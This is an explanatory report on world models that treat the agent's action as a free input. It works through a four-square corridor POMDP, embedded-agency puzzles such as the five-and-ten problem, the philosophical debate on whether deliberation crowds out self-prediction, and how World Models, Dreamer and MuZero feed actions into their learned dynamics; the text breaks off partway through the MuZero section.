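# World models that take the agent's action as a free input

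## Agents, environments and learned models

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change in response to an agent's actions. The agent might be a warehouse robot, a program that plays video games or the software that steers a car. It can use the model to predict the results of a course of action before trying it, which helps when real trials are slow or dangerous. The idea comes largely from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), describes an early version by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a control system with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

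People now use the term much more broadly. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, separates explicit world models, which can be run forward step by step, from implicit ones, in which a large network contains predictive regularities but has no dynamics function that can be run on its own. This report covers explicit models, particularly those that take an action as an input. The best-known examples are World Models (a 2018 system with the same name as the survey), Dreamer, MuZero and Genie. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) defines such a model as one that predicts the next state from the current state and "some candidate action". The action is a "candidate" because the agent has not taken it yet and may never take it.

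### A robot in a corridor

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains the mathematics with a small example that is enough to define all the terms. A robot stands in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. Square 3 is the goal. The robot has two commands, EAST and WEST. Each command moves it one square in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and one square in the opposite direction with probability 0.1. If a wall blocks the move, the robot stays where it is.

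The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the robot's square. The *action* is the command. The *transition function*, T(s, a, s′), gives the probability of ending in state s′ after taking action a in state s. So T(2, EAST, 3) is 0.9 and T(2, EAST, 1) is 0.1, while T(4, EAST, 4) is 0.9 because the wall blocks the robot. The *reward* is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Here it is 1 on arrival at square 3 and 0 otherwise. Later rewards usually count for less, because they are multiplied by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward on the fourth step is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, of the same reward on the first.

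The states, actions, transitions and rewards together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, such as "EAST in squares 1 and 2, WEST in square 4". The policy is not part of this process, so T(2, EAST, 3) is 0.9 whether the robot chose EAST after long calculation or by flipping a coin.

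Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete and correct model from the start. A learned world model has to get its transition function from a record of what the robot observed and did, in order. If the robot has issued EAST 200 times in square 2, and 180 of those attempts ended in square 3, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.9. A neural network learns the transition function by adjusting its parameters until its predictions fit the record. Unlike a table of counts, it also predicts outcomes for combinations of square and action that the record does not contain, and those predictions may be good or bad.

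### One rollout, step by step

Once the robot has a model, it can use the model's output as the next input. Start in square 1, feed in EAST, and draw a next state according to the model's probabilities. Feed that state back in with another action, and so on. The result is a *rollout*. Oh keeps the word "trajectory" for steps taken in the real environment and "rollout" for imagined ones, which is a useful habit. Here is one rollout for the plan "EAST four times":

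| Step | State fed in | Action fed in | Next state drawn from the model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square 1 | EAST | square 2 | 0 |
| 2 | square 2 | EAST | square 1 (a slip) | 0 |
| 3 | square 1 | EAST | square 2 | 0 |
| 4 | square 2 | EAST | square 3 | 1 |

Different random draws would give a different rollout, and most rollouts reach the goal sooner than this one. If each rollout stops at the goal, four EASTs from square 1 reach it in about 97 of 100 rollouts. Four WESTs reach it in about 3 of 100, because the robot sometimes slips. To compare the two plans, the planner changed the third column of the table and ran the model again, without moving the robot. The comparison did not require an estimate of how likely the robot is to choose WEST, and the model does not contain one.

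The actions can be fixed in advance or chosen along the way. Zidan and colleagues write the general case as a sequence s, a, s, a and so on, in which the model supplies each state and a policy then supplies the next action. The policy and the model are still separate functions, so one can replace the policy without changing the model.

### When the sensor does not show the state

So far the robot has always known its square. Kaelbling and colleagues instead give it a poor sensor that returns one reading at the goal and another everywhere else, so squares 1, 2 and 4 look identical. An *observation* is what the sensor returns, and when it doesn't fully reveal the state, the environment is *partially observable*. A policy that uses only the current reading must issue the same command in all three squares, although EAST is right in squares 1 and 2 and WEST is right in square 4. Choosing at random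 helps a little, since the robot won't push against the same wall forever, but memory helps much more.

The robot should remember a probability for each square, called a *belief state*. At the start it knows only that it is not at the goal, so its belief is one third each for squares 1, 2 and 4. It issues EAST and the sensor does not show the goal. The robot can be in square 2 only if it moved there successfully from square 1, which has probability 1/3 × 0.9, or 0.3. Square 4 also gets 0.3, from the case where the robot was already there and the wall stopped it. Square 1 gets about 0.067, from slips. These add up to two thirds. The missing third is the chance that the robot had arrived at the goal, which the sensor has ruled out. Dividing by two thirds gives 0.1 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4.

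The robot still doesn't see the goal after a second EAST, and its belief becomes 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736 for squares 1, 2 and 4. It is probably at the east wall, so it should now choose WEST, which has about a 68% chance of reaching the goal on the next move, compared with about 22% for EAST. After the first EAST, each command had a 45% chance. The sensor has returned the same reading throughout, so the difference comes entirely from memory.

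Written generally, the new belief in a state s′ is proportional to

O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

where b(s) is the old belief in each state s, the sum runs over all of those states, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o on arriving in s′ by action a. The last action appears in both factors. A robot that kept its sensor readings but lost its record of commands could not do this calculation. Kaelbling and colleagues show that a properly computed belief state makes the rest of the history redundant: no further detail about earlier actions and observations would add any information about the present state. They also split the agent in two, with a state estimator that updates the belief and a policy that turns the belief into an action.

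Listing every possible state and putting a probability on each works for a corridor of four squares, but nobody can do it for a kitchen seen through a camera. So modern systems learn a summary instead. A network called an encoder compresses the observations into a *latent state*, a vector of numbers on which the rest of the model operates. The 2018 World Models system, according to Zidan and colleagues, turned each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers. In Oh's general scheme, the model also carries a recurrent state from step to step, which it computes from the previous recurrent state, latent state and action. Like the belief state in the corridor, the recurrent state keeps information that the latest image does not show.

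The latent state comes with weaker guarantees, though. Its numbers have no assigned meaning, and training may keep the wrong information. *World Models*, as reported by Zidan and colleagues, warns that a network trained only to compress images may preserve a lot of visual detail irrelevant to the task and miss a feature needed to succeed at it.

With the latent state in place, one can write down the whole object. Zidan and colleagues give it as

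p(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t),

the probability of the next latent state, the next observation and the reward, given the present latent state and action. Everything to the left of the bar is something that the model predicts. The action stands to the right, with the things that the model takes as given.

### Practice in the world and practice in the model

A robot can learn to navigate the corridor without a learned model. It issues commands, records which ones led to reward, and shifts its policy towards them. Such methods are called *model-free*. They estimate which command will earn the most reward in square 2, but don't predict what EAST does there. The robot has to walk down the real corridor each time it learns something, an approach that is practical for a video game but less so for a car.

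An agent with a world model can use the model in place of the real environment in two ways. It can *plan*, which means searching for a good course of action for its current situation. The planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, for instance, runs a candidate sequence of actions through the model, scores the final latent state against an encoding of the goal, and revises the sequence repeatedly before returning one. The agent can also *learn in the model*, which means running its policy through many imagined rollouts and adjusting the policy to raise the predicted reward. It then acts from the trained policy directly, without search. Many systems mix these approaches with model-free learning, and Zidan and colleagues describe the field as a continuum.

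Another advantage, which Oh stresses, is that the model stays useful when the task changes. Suppose the goal moves from square 3 to square 1. The old policy is now mostly wrong, but EAST and WEST still have the same effects, so the agent can keep its transition function, replace the reward and plan again.

The drawback is that the agent practises in a world that may differ from the real one. Small errors compound when each prediction is the input to the next, and a policy trained inside the model tends to exploit errors that favour it. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026), which plans motions for systems whose true dynamics are unavailable, gives an example of how planning can depend on the model's accuracy. There is no collision check separate from the learned model, so an obstacle constrains the planner only if the model predicts no motion into it. The planner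 corrects for the model's errors by replanning as it goes, but the paper notes that reaching the goal in the learned model does not guarantee reaching it in reality.

### The line between the agent and the world

All of these definitions separate an agent from its environment. Only actions pass from the agent to the environment, and only observations and rewards pass back. Theorists call the division between them the *Cartesian boundary*, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter were separate substances.

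*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how much this assumes by comparing two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. His only contact with the game is through the screen he sees and the controller buttons he presses. For him the game is a function that takes a sequence of button presses and returns a sequence of pixels. To choose well, he only has to find the input with the best output, an operation mathematicians write as "arg max". He may not know which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game.

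AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, is the purest formal version of Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Each program receives a string of actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any of the worlds it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". A learned world model is far more modest than AIXI, but it takes actions as input in the same way these programs do.

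Emmy, the other character, is an *embedded agent*: she lives inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant describe four intertwined features of such agents: they have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and alter themselves, and they are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. Because Emmy is smaller than the world, she can't hold an accurate, detailed model of it in her head. Her choices also raise a problem that Alexei's don't. Her action is itself a fact about the environment. Only one action will actually happen, and it is not clear what it means to call that action better than others that never occur.

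Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives two examples of an environment affecting an agent other than through observations. A psychedelic mushroom changes the computations its eater thinks with, as well as causing odd sensations. An anvil dropped on one's own head damages the brain directly. Neither event could happen in a strictly Cartesian universe, where the environment can only send the agent observations. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) takes the opposite assumption to its limit, defining agents whose computations the environment itself performs.

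The line between agent and environment is partly a matter of convention, and reinforcement learning usually draws it well inside the robot's body. Wheels, motors and sensors count as environment because the agent cannot change them at will, and the agent is the software that issues the commands. The transition function can therefore include faults in the robot's own wheels, which may well cause the one-in-ten slip in the corridor. But the computer that runs the software, and the time it spends deciding, are still on the agent's side of the line.

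The corridor robot is as physical as Emmy, but the Cartesian model works well for it because nothing in its task depends on the robot's computer or on how the robot arrives at its commands. In other tasks, these things can matter. What does an agent gain when its model takes the action as a free input, set from outside with no probability and no cause, and which facts about the agent does such a model leave out?

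## What it means for an action to be a free input

Suppose someone watches the corridor robot for several thousand moves and notes what happens each time it is in square 2. It chooses EAST on 80% of these visits and WEST on the other 20%, and each command still works nine times in ten. The observer could summarise the record as a *joint distribution*, P(a, s′), which gives a probability to every pairing of an action with a next state. Or the observer could use a *transition kernel*, P(s′ | s, a), which gives a separate distribution over next states for each action. The robot's transition function is a kernel. Here are both for square 2:

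| Command | Joint: ends in square 3 | Joint: ends in square 1 | Kernel: ends in square 3 | Kernel: ends in square 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| WEST | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The four joint probabilities add up to 1 together, while each row of the kernel adds up to 1 by itself, because each row is a complete distribution and the command only determines which row to read. Multiplying each row of the kernel by the probability of its command gives the joint distribution, and dividing by that probability gives the kernel back (0.72 / 0.8 = 0.9). The kernel alone is not enough to recover the command's 80% probability.

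The kernel therefore supports fewer forecasts than the joint distribution, which gives a probability of 0.74 (0.72 plus 0.02) that the robot's next square will be square 3. The kernel gives only the probability of square 3 under each action, 0.9 for EAST and 0.1 for WEST.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) write in *Shaking the foundations* that in control theory and reinforcement learning, the agent is never part of the probabilistic model. It is an external process, and its actions are "indexes over families of distributions" rather than random variables. Practitioners often say that they "condition" on an action, but technically they pick one distribution out of the family. Both operations are written with the same bar, as in P(s′ | s, a), so the notation doesn't distinguish them.

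The difference becomes obvious when an action has probability zero. Suppose the robot never chooses WEST in square 2. Conditional probability is usually defined as the ratio P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A), and for WEST the numerator and denominator are both zero. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that knows its own behaviour hits this division by zero for every action it knows it won't take. The kernel still has a row for WEST, and a planner needs that row because it will reject most of the plans it compares. In a learned model, though, that row would be an extrapolation and might be wrong.

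### Seeing an action and setting one

An observer can sometimes learn things from an action that the agent itself cannot. The robot with the poor sensor starts with a belief of one third for each of squares 1, 2 and 4. Suppose a second robot in the corridor can see its square and follows the sensible policy of EAST in squares 1 and 2 and WEST in square 4. Anyone who hears the second robot issue EAST can rule out square 4. The robot with the poor sensor can't rule out any square when it issues EAST, because it didn't know its square when it chose.

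Ortega and colleagues write the two calculations side by side. Let θ be the hidden fact (here, the square), a the action and o the observation that follows. Then

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The upper line applies to an observer who knows how the action depends on θ. The lower line drops the factor P(a | θ) and applies to an agent that chose the action without knowing θ. The belief update in the corridor had the lower form, because it included the effects of EAST but no term for how likely the robot was to issue EAST in each square. An agent that used the upper line for its own commands would treat its own guesses as evidence about θ. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion and illustrate it with a game in which one box holds a prize and the other a frog. They conclude that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions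 but not from the actions themselves.

The symbol do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects* (2013), a chapter of his book *Causality*, uses do(x) to mean setting the variable X to a fixed constant x and asking how other variables respond. It extends the notation to conditional actions ("do x if you see z") and randomised policies ("do x with probability p if you see z"), so a whole policy can also be an intervention. Pearl thinks the main purpose of a causal model is to evaluate actions and policies that nobody had in mind when building it, which is also what a planner needs a world model for.

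A set of invented medical figures in Pearl's slides *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will* shows how far apart seeing and setting can be. There are 80 patients, of whom 40 took a drug. Of those 40, 20 recovered, compared with 16 of the 40 who did not take it. So the probability of recovery given the drug is 0.5, against 0.4 without it. Split the patients by sex, though, and the drug looks harmful in both groups:

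| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Women | 2 of 10 | 9 of 30 |

Men recovered more often than women with or without the drug, and most of the people who took it were men. To find the recovery rate if everyone took the drug, we keep the population at half men and half women, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If nobody took it, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. Learning that a patient took the drug therefore raises our estimate of that patient's chance of recovery, even though prescribing the drug lowers the chance.

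Pearl then keeps every number but relabels the two groups as patients with different blood pressure *after* treatment, with the drug working partly by changing blood pressure. Now the doctor should use the combined figures and prescribe the drug. Two causal structures can fit the same statistics and call for opposite decisions, so the joint distribution alone can't show what an intervention would do. Ortega and colleagues likewise warn in their own example that evaluating do(a) requires knowing which variable causes which.

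An action is a free input to a model when the model does not assign it a probability and uses P(s′ | s, a) as though it were P(s′ | s, do(a)). The same row of the kernel then applies whatever led the agent to choose a. Ortega and colleagues show that, in their example, this is safe if the model already has access to the hidden fact that guided the choice, because observing the action and setting it then lead to the same prediction. The corridor robot's square gives the model the information it needs, but a latent state compressed from camera images might not.

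Treating an action as free is a way to set up a calculation. It doesn't require the action to be uncaused, so a determinist can do it too. In his slides, Pearl contrasts a "compelled act", whose causes one can investigate, with a "free act", which is a decision. The same medical treatment can be either. A researcher studying the records can ask why the doctor prescribed a drug and learn about the patient from the answer. The doctor, while deciding, should ignore this kind of evidence. In a four-line rhyme quoted from *Causality*, Pearl advises that what an act reveals about the motives behind it should never help one decide whether to perform it. He also thinks that free will is an illusion, and asks what computational purpose the illusion serves.

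### The five-and-ten problem

Treating an action as a free input is so natural that it takes some effort to see what happens without it. Demski and Garrabrant show this with an agent that cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10 bill.

Their agent is a program, A, and the universe is another program, U. U runs A and pays out whichever amount A returns. Each program has access to the other's code, so the agent can reason about itself as one more part of the universe. A searches for a proof of a sentence of this form:

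"If A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y."

Agent A returns 5 if it finds a proof that x, the payoff from taking the $5, is greater than y, the payoff from taking the $10. Otherwise it returns 10. Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though the rule seems sensible and one would not expect a proof that $5 is the better choice.

The reason is that formal logic counts "if X then Y" as true whenever X is false. Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and returns 5. U then returns 5, so the part about 5 is true. The part about 10 is also true, though it looks absurd, because A doesn't return 10. So if P is provable, P is true.

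The agent can prove that last sentence, because it follows from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem (1955), a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, the agent finds it, and it takes the $5 because it has correctly proved that taking the $10 would lead to nothing.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent made no logical mistake. They admit that the example is slightly rigged, since the program treats 10 as its default and acts on a proof by returning 5. An agent that searches short proofs first and takes the better option according to the first one it finds will get the $10 here. But the spurious proof can be the shorter one if we replace the universe with one that behaves identically but is harder to predict.

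No real agent is sure how its hardware will behave. This uncertainty removes the division by zero, but it doesn't make the resulting predictions sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It predicts that going right would be a disaster, because a damaged agent would do many other foolish things. If it always goes left because of that prediction, it is making a mistake.

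Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, works better. With enough similar games, the agent learns what each action leads to when taken unexpectedly. This may differ from what happens when the agent takes the action routinely. For example, a security guard's occasional random theft may go unpunished, but a guard whose normal policy is to steal won't get the job.

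If a world model takes the action as an argument, the agent can compare actions without reasoning about which one it will take. We can replace U, which calls A, with a function f that takes an amount and returns the payout. Then f(5) is 5 and f(10) is 10, and the agent picks the larger. It never has to consider a sentence that begins "if A returns 10", whose truth depends on what A in fact returns. The planner can pass any amount to f, including amounts it will certainly not choose.

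Whoever writes the model has to decide where the action enters it. Demski and Garrabrant say that most of the work is dividing the universe into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent." This looks trivial in the five-and-ten problem, because the universe U runs the agent A only once. Suppose instead that U runs A twice, first to decide how much money to put on the table and then to see which bill A takes. (Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor, has this structure.) If the hole replaces only the second call, the money on the table stays fixed as the planner tries out different actions. If it replaces both calls, the money changes with the action. The planner may choose differently depending on which of these two functions it uses, and writing the action as an argument doesn't settle which one is correct.

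The designer of a world model usually decides which variable is the free input without noticing, by recording the agent's commands in one column of the data and everything else in the others. The data doesn't include the agent's source code, so the model can't prove anything spurious about that code, but it also can't detect that another part of the world depends on the same code.

### May an agent predict its own choice?

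The agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong because it reasons about what it will do. Several philosophers think an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between. Isaac Levi gave this view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". If he is right, leaving the action's probability out of a world model is necessary and not just convenient, because a model that included it would be of no use to an agent making a choice.

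Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis, on which an agent that is still choosing doesn't give any of its options a probability of exactly 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, on which it gives them no probabilities at all. The main dispute is about the strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn defended in 1977 with two arguments.

His simpler argument is that such probabilities play no part in the decision. In a passage quoted in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek, 2016), he says that a decision depends on what the agent expects each act to bring about and how much it likes the results. The agent then picks the act it likes best, however probable or improbable that act was, much as the corridor planner does.

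Spohn's other argument concerns bets. Many theorists measure a person's *credence* (degree of belief) in an event by a betting rate, which is the price of a fair bet divided by its payout. Someone who thinks 45 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 has a credence of 0.45. Spohn claims that this method fails for bets on one's own acts. Rabinowicz gives a numerical example in which act B is better than act A by 4 units. If a bet on A costs 10 and pays 15, the net gain of 5 exceeds those 4 units, so it is worth placing the bet and doing A to win it. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the gain is only 2, so it isn't worth placing. The betting rate is two thirds in both cases. Only the size of the gain matters, so no fair rate exists, and if credences are betting rates, no credence exists either.

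Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reaches the same conclusion from three premises. They are that credences fix betting rates, that an option the agent is certain not to take is not available to it, and that principles of rational choice must sometimes rule out an available option. To borrow an example from Hájek, suppose a diner who prefers red wine is choosing between red and white, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she orders red. She can simply order red, so she should pay any price up to $10 for the bet, which makes her betting rate 1. By the first premise she is certain to order red, and by the second white was never available. The rule "choose what you prefer" then had nothing to rule out, contrary to the third premise. Levi concludes that she should not have had a credence about her order. He grants that she could have one, and doesn't call it incoherent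 in itself, but says it would be a "useless epiphenomenon" as far as her deliberation is concerned.

Most replies dispute the link between credences and bets. Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no betting rate for its current options, because the offer of a bet gives it a new reason to act. He concludes only that bets are a bad way to measure this particular belief. Hájek gives the example of a man who is very confident that he'll fall asleep tonight, until he places a bet that will pay him a million dollars if he does. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, likewise holds that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

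Rabinowicz also objects that a diner who has some doubt about what she'll order may be willing to bet on red *and* order it, but not to take the bet on its own. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who would swerve and accelerate but would not accelerate without being sure of swerving. Levi answers that this changes the case, because if the diner controls both the bet and the order, there is no room for such doubt, and if she doesn't control the order, she isn't deliberating about it. This is a fair reply to the motorist example, but it doesn't defend the premise that credences are betting rates, and Levi says he always meant his argument to depend on that premise.

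Hájek also objects that a rational diner need not be certain that she'll choose rationally. Even if she is, she may still be working out which choice is rational, and until she finishes, both wines remain possible for her. He also thinks that people plainly do have credences about what they will choose. The diner knows that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol, and she knows what she ordered last time.

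Spohn claims that the probabilities an agent assigns to its own options serve no purpose. Rabinowicz replies that they do no harm and can save effort by steering an agent away from options it is very unlikely to take. Hájek points to theories that depend on them, such as Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation. In that account, an agent starts with a probability for each option, computes expected values, shifts probability towards the options that do better than its current mixture, and repeats until one option's probability is close to 1. The probabilities are useful here for describing how an agent makes up its mind, but the agent still needs a separate estimate of what each option would lead to.

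*Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that much of the disagreement is about words. The thesis holds if "credence" means something that bets reveal, as it did for Frank Ramsey, who pioneered this approach in the 1920s, but a trivial extension of his model makes the thesis false. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, thinks a deeper puzzle remains. She agrees with Hájek that several of the standard arguments are bad, but says he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) defends a distinction between deciding and predicting. A decision gives you a view of your future, just as a prediction does, but it rests on your reasons for acting and not on evidence of what is likely. In the paper's example, neuroscientists who can control your thoughts through a chip in your brain tell you that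 they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, so you can predict the walk without having decided to take it.

Both sides of the debate accept that the probability of a consequence given an option need not be derived from a probability for the option itself, and this is the most useful part of the debate for world models. Levi holds that expected-value reasoning needs only these conditional probabilities. Rabinowicz agrees that an agent could have them without having probabilities for its options, and Hájek would rather treat conditional probabilities as basic than define them as ratios. Such probabilities amount to a kernel, so a world model with a free action input doesn't depend on Levi's being right. Hájek could use the same model and store his credences about his own actions separately.

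The strong thesis does have a cost, which Rabinowicz sets out in a footnote. If an agent has a probability for some event E that depends on its choice of A, then it can work out its probability for A:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)].

If E is "the next square is square 3" for the robot in square 2, the joint distribution gave E a probability of 0.74, and the kernel gives it 0.9 for EAST and 0.1 for WEST. The formula then gives (0.74 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8, the probability of EAST that the kernel was supposed to leave out. So an agent that refuses to predict its action must also refuse to predict anything that depends on the action. Hájek uses this against the strong thesis. If his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, the thesis implies that he can't have any credence about whether she will worry while he is choosing between Iraq and Italy.

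Levi limits the thesis to the choice the agent is making now. Rabinowicz quotes him as allowing an agent to predict its own choices at other times, much as it predicts other people's. World models with a free action input usually treat the agent's later actions as free too. In the plan "EAST four times", the fourth command is as free as the first, although the robot will not issue it until it has made three moves, and may then have a good reason to choose WEST.

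## Where the action enters World Models, Dreamer, MuZero and Genie

A world model treats the fourth EAST as free because of how its designers connected the parts. They choose which network receives the action, what counts as an action, and whether any part of the system has to predict one. This last choice depends on the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong a network's predictions are and that training reduces. If the loss has no term for the action, training does not push the network to learn how probable each action is. World Models, Dreamer, MuZero and Genie all pass the action to the function that predicts the next state, and none requires that function to output an action. They differ in what they accept as an action and in where they keep the policy.

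### World Models: the policy in 867 numbers

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, divided their agent into three parts. V, for vision, compresses each video frame into a short vector z_t. M, for memory, is a recurrent network whose hidden state h_t summarises what has happened so far. It learns

P(z_{t+1} | a_t, z_t, h_t),

the probability of the next compressed frame given the action, the present compressed frame and the hidden state. C, the controller, is the policy:

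a_t = W_c [z_t h_t] + b_c.

C joins z_t and h_t into one vector, multiplies it by a weight matrix W_c and adds the constants b_c. In the paper's car-racing game, z_t has 32 numbers, h_t has 256, and the car has three controls (steering, acceleration and brake). C therefore has 288 × 3 weights and 3 constants, or 867 parameters. V has about 4.3 million parameters and M about 420,000.

At each step, V encodes the frame as z_t and C computes an action a_t. The game then returns a new frame, while M uses a_t, z_t and its hidden state h_t to compute its next hidden state. M receives the action but not the calculation behind it, so a person at a keyboard could supply the action instead. In the paper's interactive demonstration, visitors can override the controller's actions while the car drives inside the model.

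Ha and Schmidhuber collected their training data from 10,000 runs of the game in which an agent acted at random. Unlike the actions in most later datasets, random actions can't depend on anything hidden from the camera, so the prediction is the same whether an action is observed or set.

The full agent scored 906 ± 21 on the racing game over 100 random tracks. The game counts as solved at an average of 900, and the best score on its public leaderboard had been 838. A controller that received z_t without h_t wobbled, missed sharp corners and scored only 632 ± 251. M was therefore useful, but the score isn't evidence about imagined rollouts, because C was trained on the real game and never ran M forward to compare plans. An evolutionary algorithm trained C by trying many versions of its 867 numbers and favouring those that earned more reward. C used h_t as extra information about what was likely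 to happen next.

The free action input had a bigger role in the paper's other experiment, which used VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs and earns reward for every step it stays alive. M replaced the game during training, so it also had to predict whether the agent would die. The evolutionary algorithm tried out controllers that had never been run in Doom, and M predicted the consequences of their actions. Ha and Schmidhuber had to make M's predictions more random to stop the controller from exploiting its errors. They then moved the finished controller to the real game, where it survived for about 1,100 steps on average, against the 750 required.

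### Dreamer: one line of the model takes the action

*World Models* trains V, M and C one after another. Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and collaborators, trains all its parts together on a growing record of the agent's own experience. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a staged series of lessons.

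Its world model, a *recurrent state-space model*, has six parts. In the equations below, x_t is the sensor input at step t, "~" means "drawn from", and a hat marks a prediction.

- Sequence model: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
- Encoder: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)
- Dynamics predictor: ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)
- Reward predictor: r̂_t ~ p(r̂_t | h_t, z_t)
- Continue predictor: ĉ_t ~ p(ĉ_t | h_t, z_t)
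- Decoder: x̂_t ~ p(x̂_t | h_t, z_t)

The action appears only in the sequence model. It has the subscript t−1 because the agent took it just before x_t arrived. If we change it, h_t changes, and every other prediction changes through h_t.

The encoder and the dynamics predictor both produce a value for z_t, but only the encoder receives the input. During training, the loss penalises the gap between their distributions, so the dynamics predictor learns to predict the encoder's output. An imagined rollout has no input to encode, so the dynamics predictor's ẑ_t replaces z_t. The continue predictor estimates whether the episode will continue, much as M predicted death in VizDoom.

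The rest of the world model's loss measures errors in the reconstructed input, the reward and the continue flag. It has no term for the action a_{t−1}, so the model is not trained to predict it. In a demonstration by Hafner and colleagues, the model receives five images from a maze and a complete list of actions, then predicts the next 45 frames without any more images.

The policy is a separate network called the actor, which draws a_t from π(a_t | s_t), where s_t consists of h_t and z_t. To train it, Dreamer takes a situation from the record and lets the actor and the world model take turns, with one supplying an action and the other the next state, in rollouts with a horizon of 16 steps. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow after the rollout stops. Dreamer combines the two into a return for each step:

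R_t = r_t + γ c_t [(1 − λ) v_t + λ R_{t+1}].

Here γ is the discount factor, c_t is the continue flag, v_t is the critic's estimate, and λ sets how much the return relies on the critic rather than on later steps of the rollout. Dreamer uses a γ of 0.997, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 74% of its value. A 16-step rollout ends before that reward, so the agent relies on the critic to account for it. The actor then makes actions more likely if their return was higher than the critic estimated.

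The critic's estimates assume that the current actor will choose every later action. If we replaced the actor with a very different policy, those estimates would be wrong. The six equations of the world model would still apply because none of them includes the old policy, though the new policy might visit situations that are missing from the record.

When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor and does no search. The world model runs only to update h_t and z_t, so the agent feeds it hypothetical actions only during training.

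### MuZero: a search guided by a policy prior

MuZero, built at DeepMind, feeds hypothetical actions into its model every time it has to choose. Its predecessor AlphaZero did the same for Go, chess and shogi, but its programmers had supplied the rules of each game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced those rules with three learned functions:

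- Representation: s^0 = h(o_1, …, o_t)
- Dynamics: r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k)
- Prediction: p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

The function h, which is unrelated to Dreamer's h_t, turns the observations so far into a starting state. The action enters through the function g, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and the next state. The function f takes only a state and returns a value v, which estimates future reward, and a probability p for each possible action. The superscript k counts imagined steps from the present position.

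The probabilities in p are called the *policy prior*. Any Go position allows hundreds of moves, and a search that tried them all would not get far. So MuZero builds a tree of imagined positions and, at each one, follows the move with the highest score

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, and P(a) is the prior for that move. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move from this position, and N is the total for all moves. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and rises slowly.

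Suppose the prior gives EAST a probability of 0.8 and WEST 0.2, and the search has tried EAST eight times and WEST twice. If both have an average value of 0.5, EAST's bonus is about 0.35 and WEST's is about 0.26, so the search tries EAST again. If WEST's average were 0.6, its score would be about 0.86 to EAST's 0.85, and the search would try WEST instead. The bonus for a move shrinks as the search keeps trying it, so the prior has most influence early on.

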